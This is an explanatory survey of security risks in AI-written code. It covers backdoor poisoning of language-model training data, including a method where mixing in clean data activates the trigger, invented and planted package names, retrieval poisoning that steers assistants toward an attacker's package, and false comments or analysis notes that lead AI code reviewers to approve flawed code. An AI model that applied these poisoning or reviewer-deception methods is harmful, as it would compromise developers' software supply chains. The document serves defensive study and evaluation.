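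Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as models get larger. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. For the largest, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

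However, this backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, which the researchers chose because it was easy to measure during training. Writing working code with a hidden flaw is harder to learn and might take more examples. Smaller experiments gave similar results for a backdoor that switched the output from English to German and for one that made a fine-tuned model answer harmful requests. In the language experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Commercial models go through much more training after the first stage, so a poisoned behaviour might fade before anyone uses the product.

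Adding clean data can also make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, but not for other names.

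Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so training can't separate their contributions and tends to link the hidden trait to the task instead of the name. In the clean lists, the same task appears without the trait, so only the name can account for the difference. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones. It disappeared when the researchers removed the name from the poisoned prompts, and it required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

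The share of clean data also mattered. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when all or none of them were. A company that tested a suspicious batch by training a model on that batch alone could therefore see nothing wrong, approve it, and then create the backdoor by mixing it with clean data.

This is consistent with the fading that Souly and colleagues observed, because they continued training on clean text after the model had learned the backdoor, while Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned examples from the start. Clarke's team used language models of about 4 and 8 billion parameters and did not test vulnerable code. In an experiment closer to a real safety problem, adding clean examples raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the trigger was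 present. This effect was smaller than the one on language, and the effect on security flaws could be smaller too.

### Invented and planted packages

Most programs use packages, ready-made code that developers install from public registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. An assistant can cause harm by recommending a package that an attacker controls, even if the code it writes has no flaws. The only harmful part of its output may be the package's name in a list of things to install.

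Some attackers register package names that models invent, a practice just outside the definition of downstream abuse. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation called it "slopsquatting", according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

In the first large measurement, published in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found 205,474 different invented package names. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Many of the invented names were predictable, which helps an attacker, who has to register a name before a developer asks for it. In a summary of the study, dsebastien reports that 43% of the names recurred consistently across ten queries.

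*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test with five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Churilov checked the names against the live registries and removed several kinds of false alarm, such as correct import statements that use a different name from the package. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, about the same as the commercial models of 2024. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of all answers contained an invented name. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of those could reach users of several companies' products.

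Churilov found that someone had registered only 25 of 2,282 invented names, about 1%, within roughly six months. If every name were equally common, about 3 answers in 10,000 would have recommended one of these 25 packages. The true figure could be higher or lower, because models repeat some names much more than others. Researchers and registry staff also reserve names to protect people, so registration does not prove bad intent.

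At least one of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had once hosted malware. DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* describes another confirmed malicious npm package, `unused-imports`, whose name developers could confuse with that of a genuine tool. None of these cases shows that a developer installed a malicious package because a model recommended it.

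An invented package name can spread from one repository to another. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido Security found instructions for coding agents that referred to an npm package called `react-codeshift`, which had never existed. Aikido believes that a model invented the name while writing the instructions. By then, people had copied the name into 237 repositories and translated the instructions into Japanese. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could, and it then received a couple of downloads a day, which Aikido attributes to agents following the instructions.

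Models make a related mistake with GitHub repository addresses, which contain an owner's name and a project's name. Users often give only the project's name. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) found that models invented the wrong owner for 92% of recent trending repositories. Anyone could register some of the resulting addresses, so an agent asked to download a popular project could fetch a stranger's code instead.

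An attacker can also choose a package first and then steer the model towards recommending it. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) distinguishes this from a model inventing a package by accident, and studies attacks through agent skills, the downloadable instructions described in the first section. Such steering fully counts as downstream abuse because the attacker has shaped the recommendation.

An attacker can also plant altered documentation for the assistant to find. Many assistants look up relevant documents before writing code, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) planted altered documents in a collection used for this and counted how often the model's code imported the attacker's package. Success rates included 67% for GPT-4o and 51% for DeepSeek-R1. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every attack involving Rust succeeded more than half the time,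 while attacks involving JavaScript worked much less often. For one popular Python package, the attack began to have an effect once more than 3% of the relevant documents were poisoned, equal to 0.01% of the whole collection.

In these tests, package names that suggested safety or a newer version often worked, and even one that contained the word "malware" succeeded more than 30% of the time. Misspelled names did worse, probably because the models corrected them. A developer who looks only for misspellings would therefore miss many of the names that a manipulated model is most likely to recommend.

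These rates measure how often the models recommended the package, which causes harm only if someone installs it. Ye and colleagues assume that victims don't know the correct package name, don't read the retrieved documents and run the code without checking it. Some developers work this way, especially after an error about a missing package, but the experiment did not measure how many. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

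### Keeping bad packages out

The simplest check is whether a package exists. This mostly catches names that would have failed to install anyway, and it stops working once an attacker registers the name. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector for Python packages. Half of the names it flagged were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so an existence check would have passed them.

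Retrieval makes models less likely to invent package names by accident. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared several methods on eight models and found that retrieval cut the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. But *ImportSnare* exploited retrieval, so the retrieved documents have to come from a source that outsiders can't edit. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a way to prevent invented names by monitoring the model while it writes. Churilov warns that if a method relies on the registry to decide which names are valid, an attacker can make an invented name look genuine by registering it.

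An approved list gives stronger protection. Developers and agents can install only packages that someone has already checked, usually from the company's own copy of the registry. This blocks invented names, lookalikes and planted recommendations, because none of them should be on the list. The difficulty comes when a developer asks to add a new package. Aikido Security advises people to verify the publisher as well as the name. Whoever approves the request can also check how long the project has existed and whether its official website links to that package. If they ask the same assistant whether the package is safe, its answer may draw on the same planted documents.

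Pinning a package's version protects a project from later changes to that package. The project records the exact version it uses, preferably with a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, so that every installation fetches the same code. If an attacker takes over a good package and publishes a malicious update, the project will not install it automatically. But if the pinned version is itself malicious, the project will keep installing it.

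Teams can reduce some of the remaining risk with a waiting period, which blocks any package or version less than, say, two weeks old. TechTarget's *Slopsquatting explained* notes that traditional scanners can miss these attacks because the malicious package is often newly registered. Waiting gives researchers and registry staff time to find and remove it. A patient attacker can register a name early and leave it alone until the period has passed, so the delay works best alongside an approved list. The delay can also hold back urgent security fixes, so teams need a quick way to make exceptions.

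All three rules work best when the installation system enforces them. A written policy depends on someone reading the package name, and an agent that installs its own packages may never show that name to anyone.

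## What do static analysis, tests and formal proof catch?

Static analysis catches common flaws such as SQL injection fairly well, but its catch rate on generated code has ranged from zero to about 94%, depending mostly on which flaws the researchers chose. In *Hidden in the Comments*, two conventional analysers caught 21% and 32% of the flaws induced by planted text. Tests and formal proofs cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test or wrote down as a property to prove. Unless somebody specifies who is allowed to see a record, all of these methods can miss the absence of a permission check.

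### One flawed function, five checks

The online shop's order lookup might look like this in Python:

```python
def find_orders(surname):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
    return db.execute(query)
```

The flaw is in the second line, which joins the visitor's text to the database command. A safe version would put a placeholder in the command and send the surname separately, so the database could never treat it as an instruction.

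A pattern rule looks for code of a certain shape. Bandit, a free scanner for Python, breaks a program into a tree of its parts and compares them with a list of risky constructions. Semgrep, another scanner, uses rules that resemble the code they match. According to *SPLASH* (2026), such tools are very good at flagging dangerous code that is present, including queries built this way, so either would probably flag the shop's function. A crude rule would also flag a query that joins two pieces of fixed text, even though no visitor can influence it.

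Data-flow tracking follows outside text from where it enters a program to dangerous operations such as database calls. CodeQL does this across a whole project, so it should report the shop's flaw if it also has the code for the web page that collects the surname. It might report nothing if given only these three lines, because they don't show where the surname comes from.

A unit test runs a function on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The shop's function passes with "Smith" but fails with "O'Brien", because the apostrophe ends the quoted text early and the database rejects the command. A developer might treat this as a minor bug with Irish names and miss the security flaw.

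A fuzzer runs a program on a large number of automatically generated inputs. Some would contain an apostrophe, which would soon cause a database error in the shop's function. But a fuzzer also needs an oracle, a rule for deciding whether a run went wrong. *SAFuzz* (Yang, Inani and colleagues, 2026) used four, which detect crashes, timeouts, number overflows and different answers to the same input. If the function caught database errors and returned an empty list, all four could miss the flaw. An oracle that checked whether every returned order had the requested surname would be more likely to catch it.

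A formal proof covers every possible input. The developer states a property, for example that the surname can never change the structure of the database command, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the code has it. The proof would fail here, but the same flawed code could pass if the developer asked the verifier to prove only that the function returns a list of orders.

### Measured catch rates

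*Hidden in the Comments* also tested screening on roughly 6,000 flawed completions that its planted comments had led the ten models to write. Bandit flagged 21.4% of them, a simple data-flow checker flagged 32.1%, and Phi-3, a small language model used as a judge, flagged 71.0%. All three together flagged 78.4%, so about one in five would still have got through.

These figures are partly circular, because the three screens were among the five detectors that decided which completions were flawed. When the researchers left each screen out of the decision, the catch rates fell slightly, to 20.7%, 31.4% and 67.9%, so the strongest screen missed about a third. No person checked the labels. Flaws that every detector missed aren't counted, which probably makes the screens look better than they are. The results also include no false alarm rates for the screens, and a screen that flagged every completion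 would have scored 100%.

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) compared static analyzers with human review. One reviewer read 1,080 Python samples written by GPT-4o, and a second independently checked a tenth of them. They judged that 39% of the samples had the flaw the task was designed to bring out. CodeQL caught 34% of those and Semgrep caught 54%. Semgrep rated 60% of all samples secure, almost the same share as the reviewers did, but often not the same samples, so comparing only the totals would overstate its accuracy.

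The table adds results from *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026), which checked working Python programs written by three models on three benchmarks. The false alarm rates follow from each study's published figures.

| Study and tasks | Tool | Who or what decided that code was flawed | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hidden in the Comments* | Bandit | Other detectors | 21% | Not reported |
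| *Hidden in the Comments* | Data-flow checker | Other detectors | 31% | Not reported |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | CodeQL | Human reviewers | 34% | About 11% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | Semgrep | Human reviewers | 54% | About 32% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, SecEvalPlus | Semgrep and Bandit | Security tests | 4–6% | About 2–8% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, *BaxBench*, one model | Semgrep and Bandit | Working attacks | 32% | About 36% |
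| Lunghi and colleagues, RiskyPy | Semgrep and Bandit | A language model | 80–94% | About 70–86% |

The same two scanners caught about 5% of flawed programs on the SecEvalPlus benchmark and most of them on RiskyPy. SecEvalPlus includes many flaws that don't match a recognisable code pattern. RiskyPy kept a task only if a scanner had flagged a model's solution to it, so a high catch rate was almost guaranteed. The scanners also flagged most of the secure RiskyPy programs. On *BaxBench*, they flagged secure applications slightly more often than exploitable ones, so an alert didn't help a reviewer tell whether an attack would work.

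Alerts can be more reliable than that. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, a 2026 study of generated projects, a human expert confirmed 82% of the CodeQL alerts and 74% of the Semgrep alerts in a random sample. The expert checked only code that the tools had flagged, so these figures don't show what share of vulnerabilities the tools catch.

### Flaws that a solver can prove

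*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) used the Z3 solver to look for flaws in 3,500 programs written by seven models. The paper's analysis engine, COBALT, reported at least one vulnerability in 55.8% of the programs, and Z3 proved 1,055 of the findings.

Their main example is a line of C that reserves memory for a list of *n* integers, each taking 4 bytes. The program multiplies *n* by 4 to get the size. A 32-bit number can hold only 2³² different values, so a larger result wraps round to a small one, like a car's mileage counter passing its maximum. The engine asks Z3 whether any *n* exists for which

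*n* × 4 < *n*, in 32-bit arithmetic.

Z3 can return a specific number, such as 2³⁰ + 1. Multiplying that by 4 gives 2³² + 4, which wraps round to 4. The program therefore reserves 4 bytes for more than a billion integers, and writing them would overwrite other data in memory.

The proof shows that the multiplication can overflow if *n* can be any 32-bit number, but not that an attacker can choose *n*, since code elsewhere may limit it. On most current machines, C also does this multiplication with 64-bit numbers, so 2³⁰ + 1 causes no overflow. Some of the flaws were certainly real, because Blain and Noiseux built test programs for seven selected findings of various kinds, and six of the programs failed at runtime.

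They then compared COBALT with other tools on an earlier set of 250 programs, in which Z3 had proved 90 findings. CodeQL detected none of the 90. Five other tools, including Semgrep and Bandit, detected two in total, and only because those programs also used a risky text-handling function.

The choice of flaws probably explains most of this result. Blain and Noiseux chose the 90 cases because Z3 had proved them, which favours arithmetic flaws over, say, a badly built database query. Two of the study's five prompt categories covered memory allocation and integer arithmetic. They did not run CodeQL on the other 72 findings, so its catch rate on those is unknown. Firouzi and Ghafari tested a wider range of flaws and found that CodeQL caught about a third.

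CodeQL has a rule for this overflow in the same suite that Blain and Noiseux ran, although they describe the overflow as something data-flow tools can't detect without reasoning about the actual numbers. GitHub's *Overflow in uncontrolled allocation size* explains that the rule looks for user input that a program multiplies to get a memory size without first checking the input's range. In a short generated function, *n* is often a parameter, as the surname is in the shop's function, so the rule has no user input to follow. CodeQL might do better on a complete program.

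That explanation doesn't cover the 22 proven cases written in Python, where ordinary integers can't overflow. The paper doesn't explain what Z3 proved about them. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, so they have an interest in COBALT doing well. Their experiment is good evidence that common scanners miss unchecked arithmetic in short C functions, but it doesn't show much about how well CodeQL screens generated code in general.

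### Missing checks and unwritten rules

Suppose the shop fixes its database query but lets any logged-in customer open any order by changing the number in the web address. The code is missing a line that checks whether the order belongs to the customer. A pattern rule won't catch this because no dangerous text reaches the database and there is no faulty line to match.

*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) explains why nobody can write a general rule for authorisation flaws. In every application, an injection flaw breaks the rule that outside text must not alter a command. Authorisation instead depends on a relation, permitted(*u*, *r*), which each application defines for itself to state whether user *u* may act on resource *r*. A page that shows any invoice to any employee may be a serious leak in one company and intended in another, even if the code is identical.

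CodeQL and Semgrep have authorisation rules, but these check for standard guards, such as a login requirement. Duarte and colleagues tested both tools on 30 published authorisation flaws from 25 open-source projects, and neither found any. Semgrep produced 6,398 alerts on the vulnerable versions, but only 66 were in the right file or on the right route. A system that directed a language model through each application one route at a time found 19 of the 30.

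*Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) points out a related problem with data-flow tracking. To check authorisation, an analysis must establish whose value it is following as well as whether the value came from outside. For example, a customer's own order number and somebody else's take the same path through the shop's code.

Business-logic errors, which break a company's own rules, are similar. The shop might let customers use a single-use discount code twice, or refund more than they paid. *Anota* (2025) compared scanners with a method in which developers add notes to the code about what it should allow. Semgrep and Pysa, a data-flow tool, missed many of the flaws even though the researchers had configured them to track the inputs and operations that mattered.

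Tests and proofs can catch these errors once someone has stated the rule. A test could log in as one customer, request another customer's order and check that the request is refused. A fuzzer could check the same thing with thousands of order numbers, but without that rule it would get a normal page each time and report nothing.

Automatic proof makes it easy to forget this step. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, programmers can add postconditions that state what must be true when a function finishes, and the verifier tries to prove them. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) notes that even a simple function may need more lines of these annotations than of working code, so developers have a reason to let a model write them.

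In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined what such proofs covered. They rebuilt an existing system for generating Dafny programs, using Claude Opus 4.7, and ran it on a set of short programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. For these, the verifier had proved basic properties, such as that the program would finish, but not that it gave the right answer. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification. A few of the other postconditions might still have been useful, since a postcondition can state a proper requirement by itself.

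Even a stated property can be too weak. In one of the paper's examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition requires only a result of zero or more, so a function that always returns 0 passes. Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that always tied the proof to a specification, and between 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

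This matters more when an attacker can influence the model, because the same planted text could affect both the code and the property the code must satisfy. *AxDafny* (2026) treats the specification as trusted and checks whether the model has changed it or used a shortcut that makes the proof empty. A person still has to decide whether the original specification is right.

### Scanning while the model writes

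Some systems send a scanner's alerts straight back to the model. Lunghi and colleagues ran the scanner Semgrep after each line a model wrote. When Semgrep raised an alert, their software deleted the flagged code, added the warning to the prompt and let the model continue.

In the best case, with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, scanning raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. The share judged secure rose from 54.3% to 77.6%, but the share that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own code without a scanner did almost as well, at 63.5%, though the model produced about ten times as much text. Scanning brought no significant gain for two older Qwen models or on the other two benchmarks.

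It worked best when a fix needed only a simple replacement, such as swapping an unsafe XML reader for a safe one. When the fix meant restructuring the program, the Qwen models often broke it.

False alarms also do more damage when a model responds to them, because it may change code that a developer used to false alarms would leave alone. The applications in *BaxBench* had to accept outside connections, and Semgrep warned against the setting that allowed this. Although instructed to put the task first, the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. With DeepSeek, the share of working, secure applications fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

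Surikov used a similar loop with the four Claude models from his earlier test. He sent each model the alerts from CodeQL and Bandit and its own review of the code, written in a separate step. The average number of alerts fell by 57%, compared with 42% when the model received only the review. But depending on the model and the set-up, 15% to 22% of the fixes introduced a new kind of alert.

CodeQL and Bandit also scored the results, so Surikov's 57% is a reduction in alerts, and security may have improved much less. In experiments by Lunghi and colleagues on RiskyPy, scanner feedback significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but a separate security check confirmed a significant gain in only two. Surikov also did not test whether the programs still worked.

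Neither study used planted text. In an attacked project, the planted instruction would normally still be in the context while the model rewrote the code, so the model might put the flaw back in a form that the scanner doesn't recognise.

### Choosing a method

Pattern rules are fast enough to run on every change. They suit flaws with a recognisable shape and a standard fix, such as the shop's database query. A team can let a few precise rules block a merge and treat the rest as advice. Data-flow analysis works better when outside text passes through several functions before it does damage, but it can trace that path only if it has the complete application.

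Tests are well suited to checking rules specific to a business, such as who may see which records. Whoever writes them should work from the requirements, because a model that read planted text while writing the code could repeat the resulting mistake in the tests. The tests need both ordinary and unusual inputs, and at least two user accounts to check who can see which records.

Fuzzing suits code that reads complicated files, manages memory or must finish within a time limit. Yang and colleagues found that adding fuzzing to generated unit tests raised the share of bugs caught from 67.3% to 79.5% on a set of algorithmic problems. About half of their programs came from prompts that deliberately encouraged a bug, and the bugs were mostly problems such as slow algorithms and number overflows, so the gain may not carry over to injection flaws or missing permission checks.

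Proof takes the most preparation and makes sense for small pieces of code where a mistake would be serious and the rules rarely change, such as the function that decides whether a customer may open an order. Someone who knows those rules should write the property to be proved, or at least read it before accepting the proof.

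## Can a second model review the code?

A second model can catch many flaws that people miss, but claims about the code can sway its verdict. One AI reviewer found 53.6% of a set of recent Linux bugs that had all passed human review. In an experiment with 11 model set-ups, false notes that a safety check existed cut detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Keeping the code author's text out of the security review removes one source of such claims. Checking each claim in a separate step clearly helped one of the two models tested, but telling a reviewer to be sceptical has not worked reliably.

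### What AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer can read every change in full, which few teams manage by hand. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system the company runs on nearly all its own pull requests. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, try to verify what they found and rank the results by severity. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic adopted the system. It once flagged a one-line change that would have broken a live service's login system, and the engineer said they would not have caught the problem alone. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, which is less than the cost of half an hour of an engineer's time at the rate Haynes used.

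Anthropic, which sells this system, does not report its miss rate. The company's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but someone who ignores a bad finding may not bother to mark it.

Sashiko, an AI reviewer built for the Linux kernel, went through code behind the 1,000 most recent bug fixes and found 53.6% of the bugs, according to the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*. Human reviewers had missed all of these bugs, so the result shows that an AI reviewer can add a lot to human review, even in a project with expert reviewers. The project calls Sashiko's result "in some sense" better than that of human reviewers, but the test can't compare the two fairly because it left out every bug that people had caught.

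Kernel developers disagree about Sashiko's false alarm rate. The Linux Foundation puts it at well under 20%, based on a limited manual check. Kozlowski's *Stop false review statements* (2026) puts it at roughly 80–90%, while another developer in the same discussion trusts Sashiko's feedback significantly more than human reviews. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) reports a similar dispute, in which Andrew Morton cited a hit rate of about 60% and Lorenzo Stoakes replied that this counted whole reviews, not individual comments.

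The hit rate depends heavily on whether it is counted per review or per comment. Suppose that 100 reviews contain five comments each, and that 60 of the reviews identify one real bug while the other 40 identify none. The hit rate is 60% per review, but only 60 of the 500 comments are right, so 88% are false alarms. Morton and Kozlowski could therefore both be describing the same tool accurately. The project said in its announcement, *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, that it badly needed better benchmarks, especially for false alarms.

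*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. Developers can turn down correct suggestions, so the other 83.4% were not necessarily false alarms. But a team used to dismissing five in six AI suggestions could easily dismiss a warning about a planted flaw.

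Recent models can find serious vulnerabilities. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, 14 of them high-severity. When Blain and Noiseux asked models to review their own code, the models recognised 78.7% of the proven flaws. However, every program in that test was flawed, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%.

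### Claims that arrive with the code

In the online shop, an AI reviewer would probably receive a description of the order-lookup function as well as its code. Shahriar and colleagues describe two popular review tools that also give the model each pull request's title and description, along with branch names or commit messages. The assistant that wrote the function might have written the description too. If planted text had influenced both, the reviewer would receive the flawed code with an assurance that the query was safe.

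Shahriar and colleagues gave eight models the same code with different text around it. In one comparison, the prompt either praised smooth development or warned of the damage a missed vulnerability could cause. All eight models found a smaller share of the flaws in C and C++ code with the first wording, by an average of 25 percentage points.

A team chooses its own prompt, so an attacker can't normally change its wording. An attacker can more easily fake reports of earlier checks, which had large but less predictable effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate was 28 points higher when the prompt said that an automated analysis had marked the code vulnerable than when it said the code was safe. GPT-5.2's rate was 9 points lower, as if compensating for the earlier verdict.

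Suspicion did not make the models better at telling vulnerable code from fixed code. Whenever they caught more flaws, they also wrongly flagged nearly as many additional fixed functions. In the tests that changed the author's reputation, only about half of the functions they flagged were vulnerable, which is about what flagging at random would achieve, because half of the functions in the test set were vulnerable.

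The author's reputation also had about twice as large an effect on reviews of flaws that require reasoning about a program's state, such as using memory after the program has released it, as on reviews of flaws with a recognisable pattern. Scanners have trouble with many flaws of the first type, so a team is likely to rely on an AI reviewer for the flaws where outside claims affect its reviews most.

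### Liu and Gao's experiment

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested claims that can be checked against the code, unlike a statement about the author's reputation. The study used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a public collection of real vulnerabilities. Each pair contains a vulnerable function and its developers' fixed version. A good reviewer should flag the vulnerable version and clear the fixed one.

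Liu and Gao built a static analyser that writes notes about each risky operation in a function, such as reading an item from a list. A note can contain a guarantee, for example that the program has already checked the item's position against the list's length, or a concern that no such check exists. They then asked models to judge the functions under six conditions that differed only in the notes.

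| Condition | Notes given to the model | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | None | Vulnerable and fixed |
| All true notes | Everything the analyser reported | Vulnerable and fixed |
| Relevant true notes | True notes about the operations that the fix affected | Vulnerable and fixed |
| Irrelevant true notes | True concerns about other operations | Vulnerable and fixed |
| False assurance | An invented guarantee that the missing check exists | Vulnerable only |
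| False alarm | An invented concern that the check added by the fix is missing | Fixed only |

A model could tell that the false notes were wrong by reading the function. In one example, a note described line 12 as checking whether a number was negative, but line 12 contained only `return -1;`. Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations, so a difference in the verdicts would come from the notes' content rather than their presence.

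In the experiment, 11 model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI performed 16,572 audits. The main comparisons used 187 of the pairs, and the rest were used for repeat tests and trying out countermeasures.

Without notes, the models differed mostly in how readily they flagged code. One DeepSeek model found 45% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged about 27% of the fixed ones. Another, which reasoned at length before answering, found 78% but wrongly flagged 64%. Giving these two models all the true notes raised their accuracy by about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

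False assurances had a larger effect. The first DeepSeek model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given relevant true notes and 64% when given false assurances. Of the 83 functions in that comparison, it missed ten with false assurances that it had caught with true notes, and caught one that it had missed. Liu and Gao later tested seven models, and false assurances significantly lowered detection for four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points.

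False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations, and they sometimes raised it. For example, deepseek-chat correctly cleared 67% of the fixed functions when given true notes and 79% when the notes falsely said that the check was missing.

Accuracy alone can hide how much a note influences a model, because a model that already flags nearly everything has little room to flag more. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

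- assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | relevant true notes), for vulnerable functions
- alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | relevant true notes), for fixed functions
- asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

Here P(safe | false assurance) means the share of functions that the model calls safe when it receives a false assurance. If models followed both kinds of false note equally, the asymmetry would be zero. Across the seven later models, the average assurance shift was +0.11 and the average alarm shift was −0.06, so false alarms moved verdicts slightly toward "safe". The average asymmetry was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24. Liu and Gao fixed this hypothesis and its analysis before running those models, so the result is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of measure.

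The size of the effect is less certain. On the 300 pairs kept for the final test, false assurances lowered deepseek-chat's score by 6 points, which was not significant. They lowered the score of Alibaba's qwen-plus by 11 points, although that model had seemed unaffected on the first set. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, and none came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The prompt also described the analysis as "exact for this function's code", so the models had been told to rely on the notes. The models might give less weight to a comment from an unknown contributor.

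### Why false assurances get through

The models' written answers suggest an explanation. When a note falsely claims that a check is missing, the model looks for it at the operation, finds it and clears the function. A false claim that the check exists instead gives the model a reason to move on to another part of the code, and nothing directs it to the lines that would disprove the claim, even though they are in its input.

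Deepseek-chat openly disputed at least 80% of the false alarms and 28% of the false assurances. Those figures come from an automatic search for phrases of disagreement, which missed some cases. Two other models labelled a sample of answers from the DeepSeek models and found a smaller gap, with roughly 70–81% of false alarms and 43–50% of false assurances disputed. Qwen-plus was an exception and disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms.

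False assurances might be harder to disprove than false alarms, since finding one check is easier than establishing that none exists. Liu and Gao tested this by asking deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately. It refuted 76% of the claims in the false assurances and 79% of those in the false alarms, so it could usually spot a false assurance when asked to check it. The difference was larger for whole functions, which often came with several false claims. Among 57 pairs, the model refuted every false claim for 48 fixed functions but only 36 vulnerable ones. The asymmetry is therefore probably due partly to difficulty but mostly to the model's failure to check.

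Many teams ask a model to sort through alerts from the scanners described in the previous section. The asymmetry suggests that false alerts do relatively little harm there, but a scanner's guarantees that code is safe are riskier. If a scanner wrongly reports that a program has cleaned a visitor's input, or if its report describes an older version of the code, the AI reviewer may accept the guarantee and skip the vulnerable line.

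### Descriptions and comments from an attacker

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that persuasive descriptions and comments got AI reviewers to approve 32 of 33 code changes that reintroduced known flaws. Removing this text restored detection in every case where it had changed the verdict.

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) reports a much more reassuring result. Thornton wrote 100 short programs with one vulnerability each and had eight models review them both without comments and with comments falsely claiming the code was safe. Without comments, the five commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, caught 89–96% of the flaws, and the three open-weight models caught 53–72%. The false comments changed these rates by at most about 5 percentage points in either direction, and none of the changes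 was statistically significant.

This also contrasts sharply with *Hidden in the Comments*, where planted comments led small models to write flawed code most of the time. Thornton suggests that the task explains the difference. A model writing code can follow a comment because nothing else determines the next line, whereas a model reviewing code can see the finished line, which can contradict the comment.

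Thornton's result probably holds for the narrow kind of attack he tested. His comments were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who adapts the text to a particular reviewer. The programs were typically 15 to 60 lines long and fitted in one file. In a real project, the claim that makes a change look safe may concern code elsewhere, which the reviewer would have to find. Thornton also tested only comments, while real reviewers receive descriptions and commit messages too.

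Thornton's averages could also hide some successful deception. Across the five commercial models, the false comments coincided with 14 new misses and 13 new catches. Much of this may be random variation, because he ran each case only once. But an attacker benefits from the misses and loses nothing from catches on other people's code. The test could also have failed to detect a small effect. Thornton calculated that even five new misses in 100 programs, with no new catches, would not have been statistically significant.

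The models missed some flaws regardless of the code's comments. Four of the five commercial models missed a timing leak in a login check, where the check's running time revealed secret information, the same type of flaw as the Django one described earlier. Three missed a race condition, in which something changes after a program checks a permission but before it acts on it. An attacker who picks a flaw like these may not need to persuade the reviewer that the code is safe.

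### Withholding the author's text

The most direct countermeasure is to have the model judge the code before it reads anything the author wrote about it. The review software sends the changed code and the surrounding files but leaves out the title, description, commit message and comments, so the author can't use them to reassure the model. An agent that can search the project may still find this text there, so the software also has to remove it from the agent's copy.

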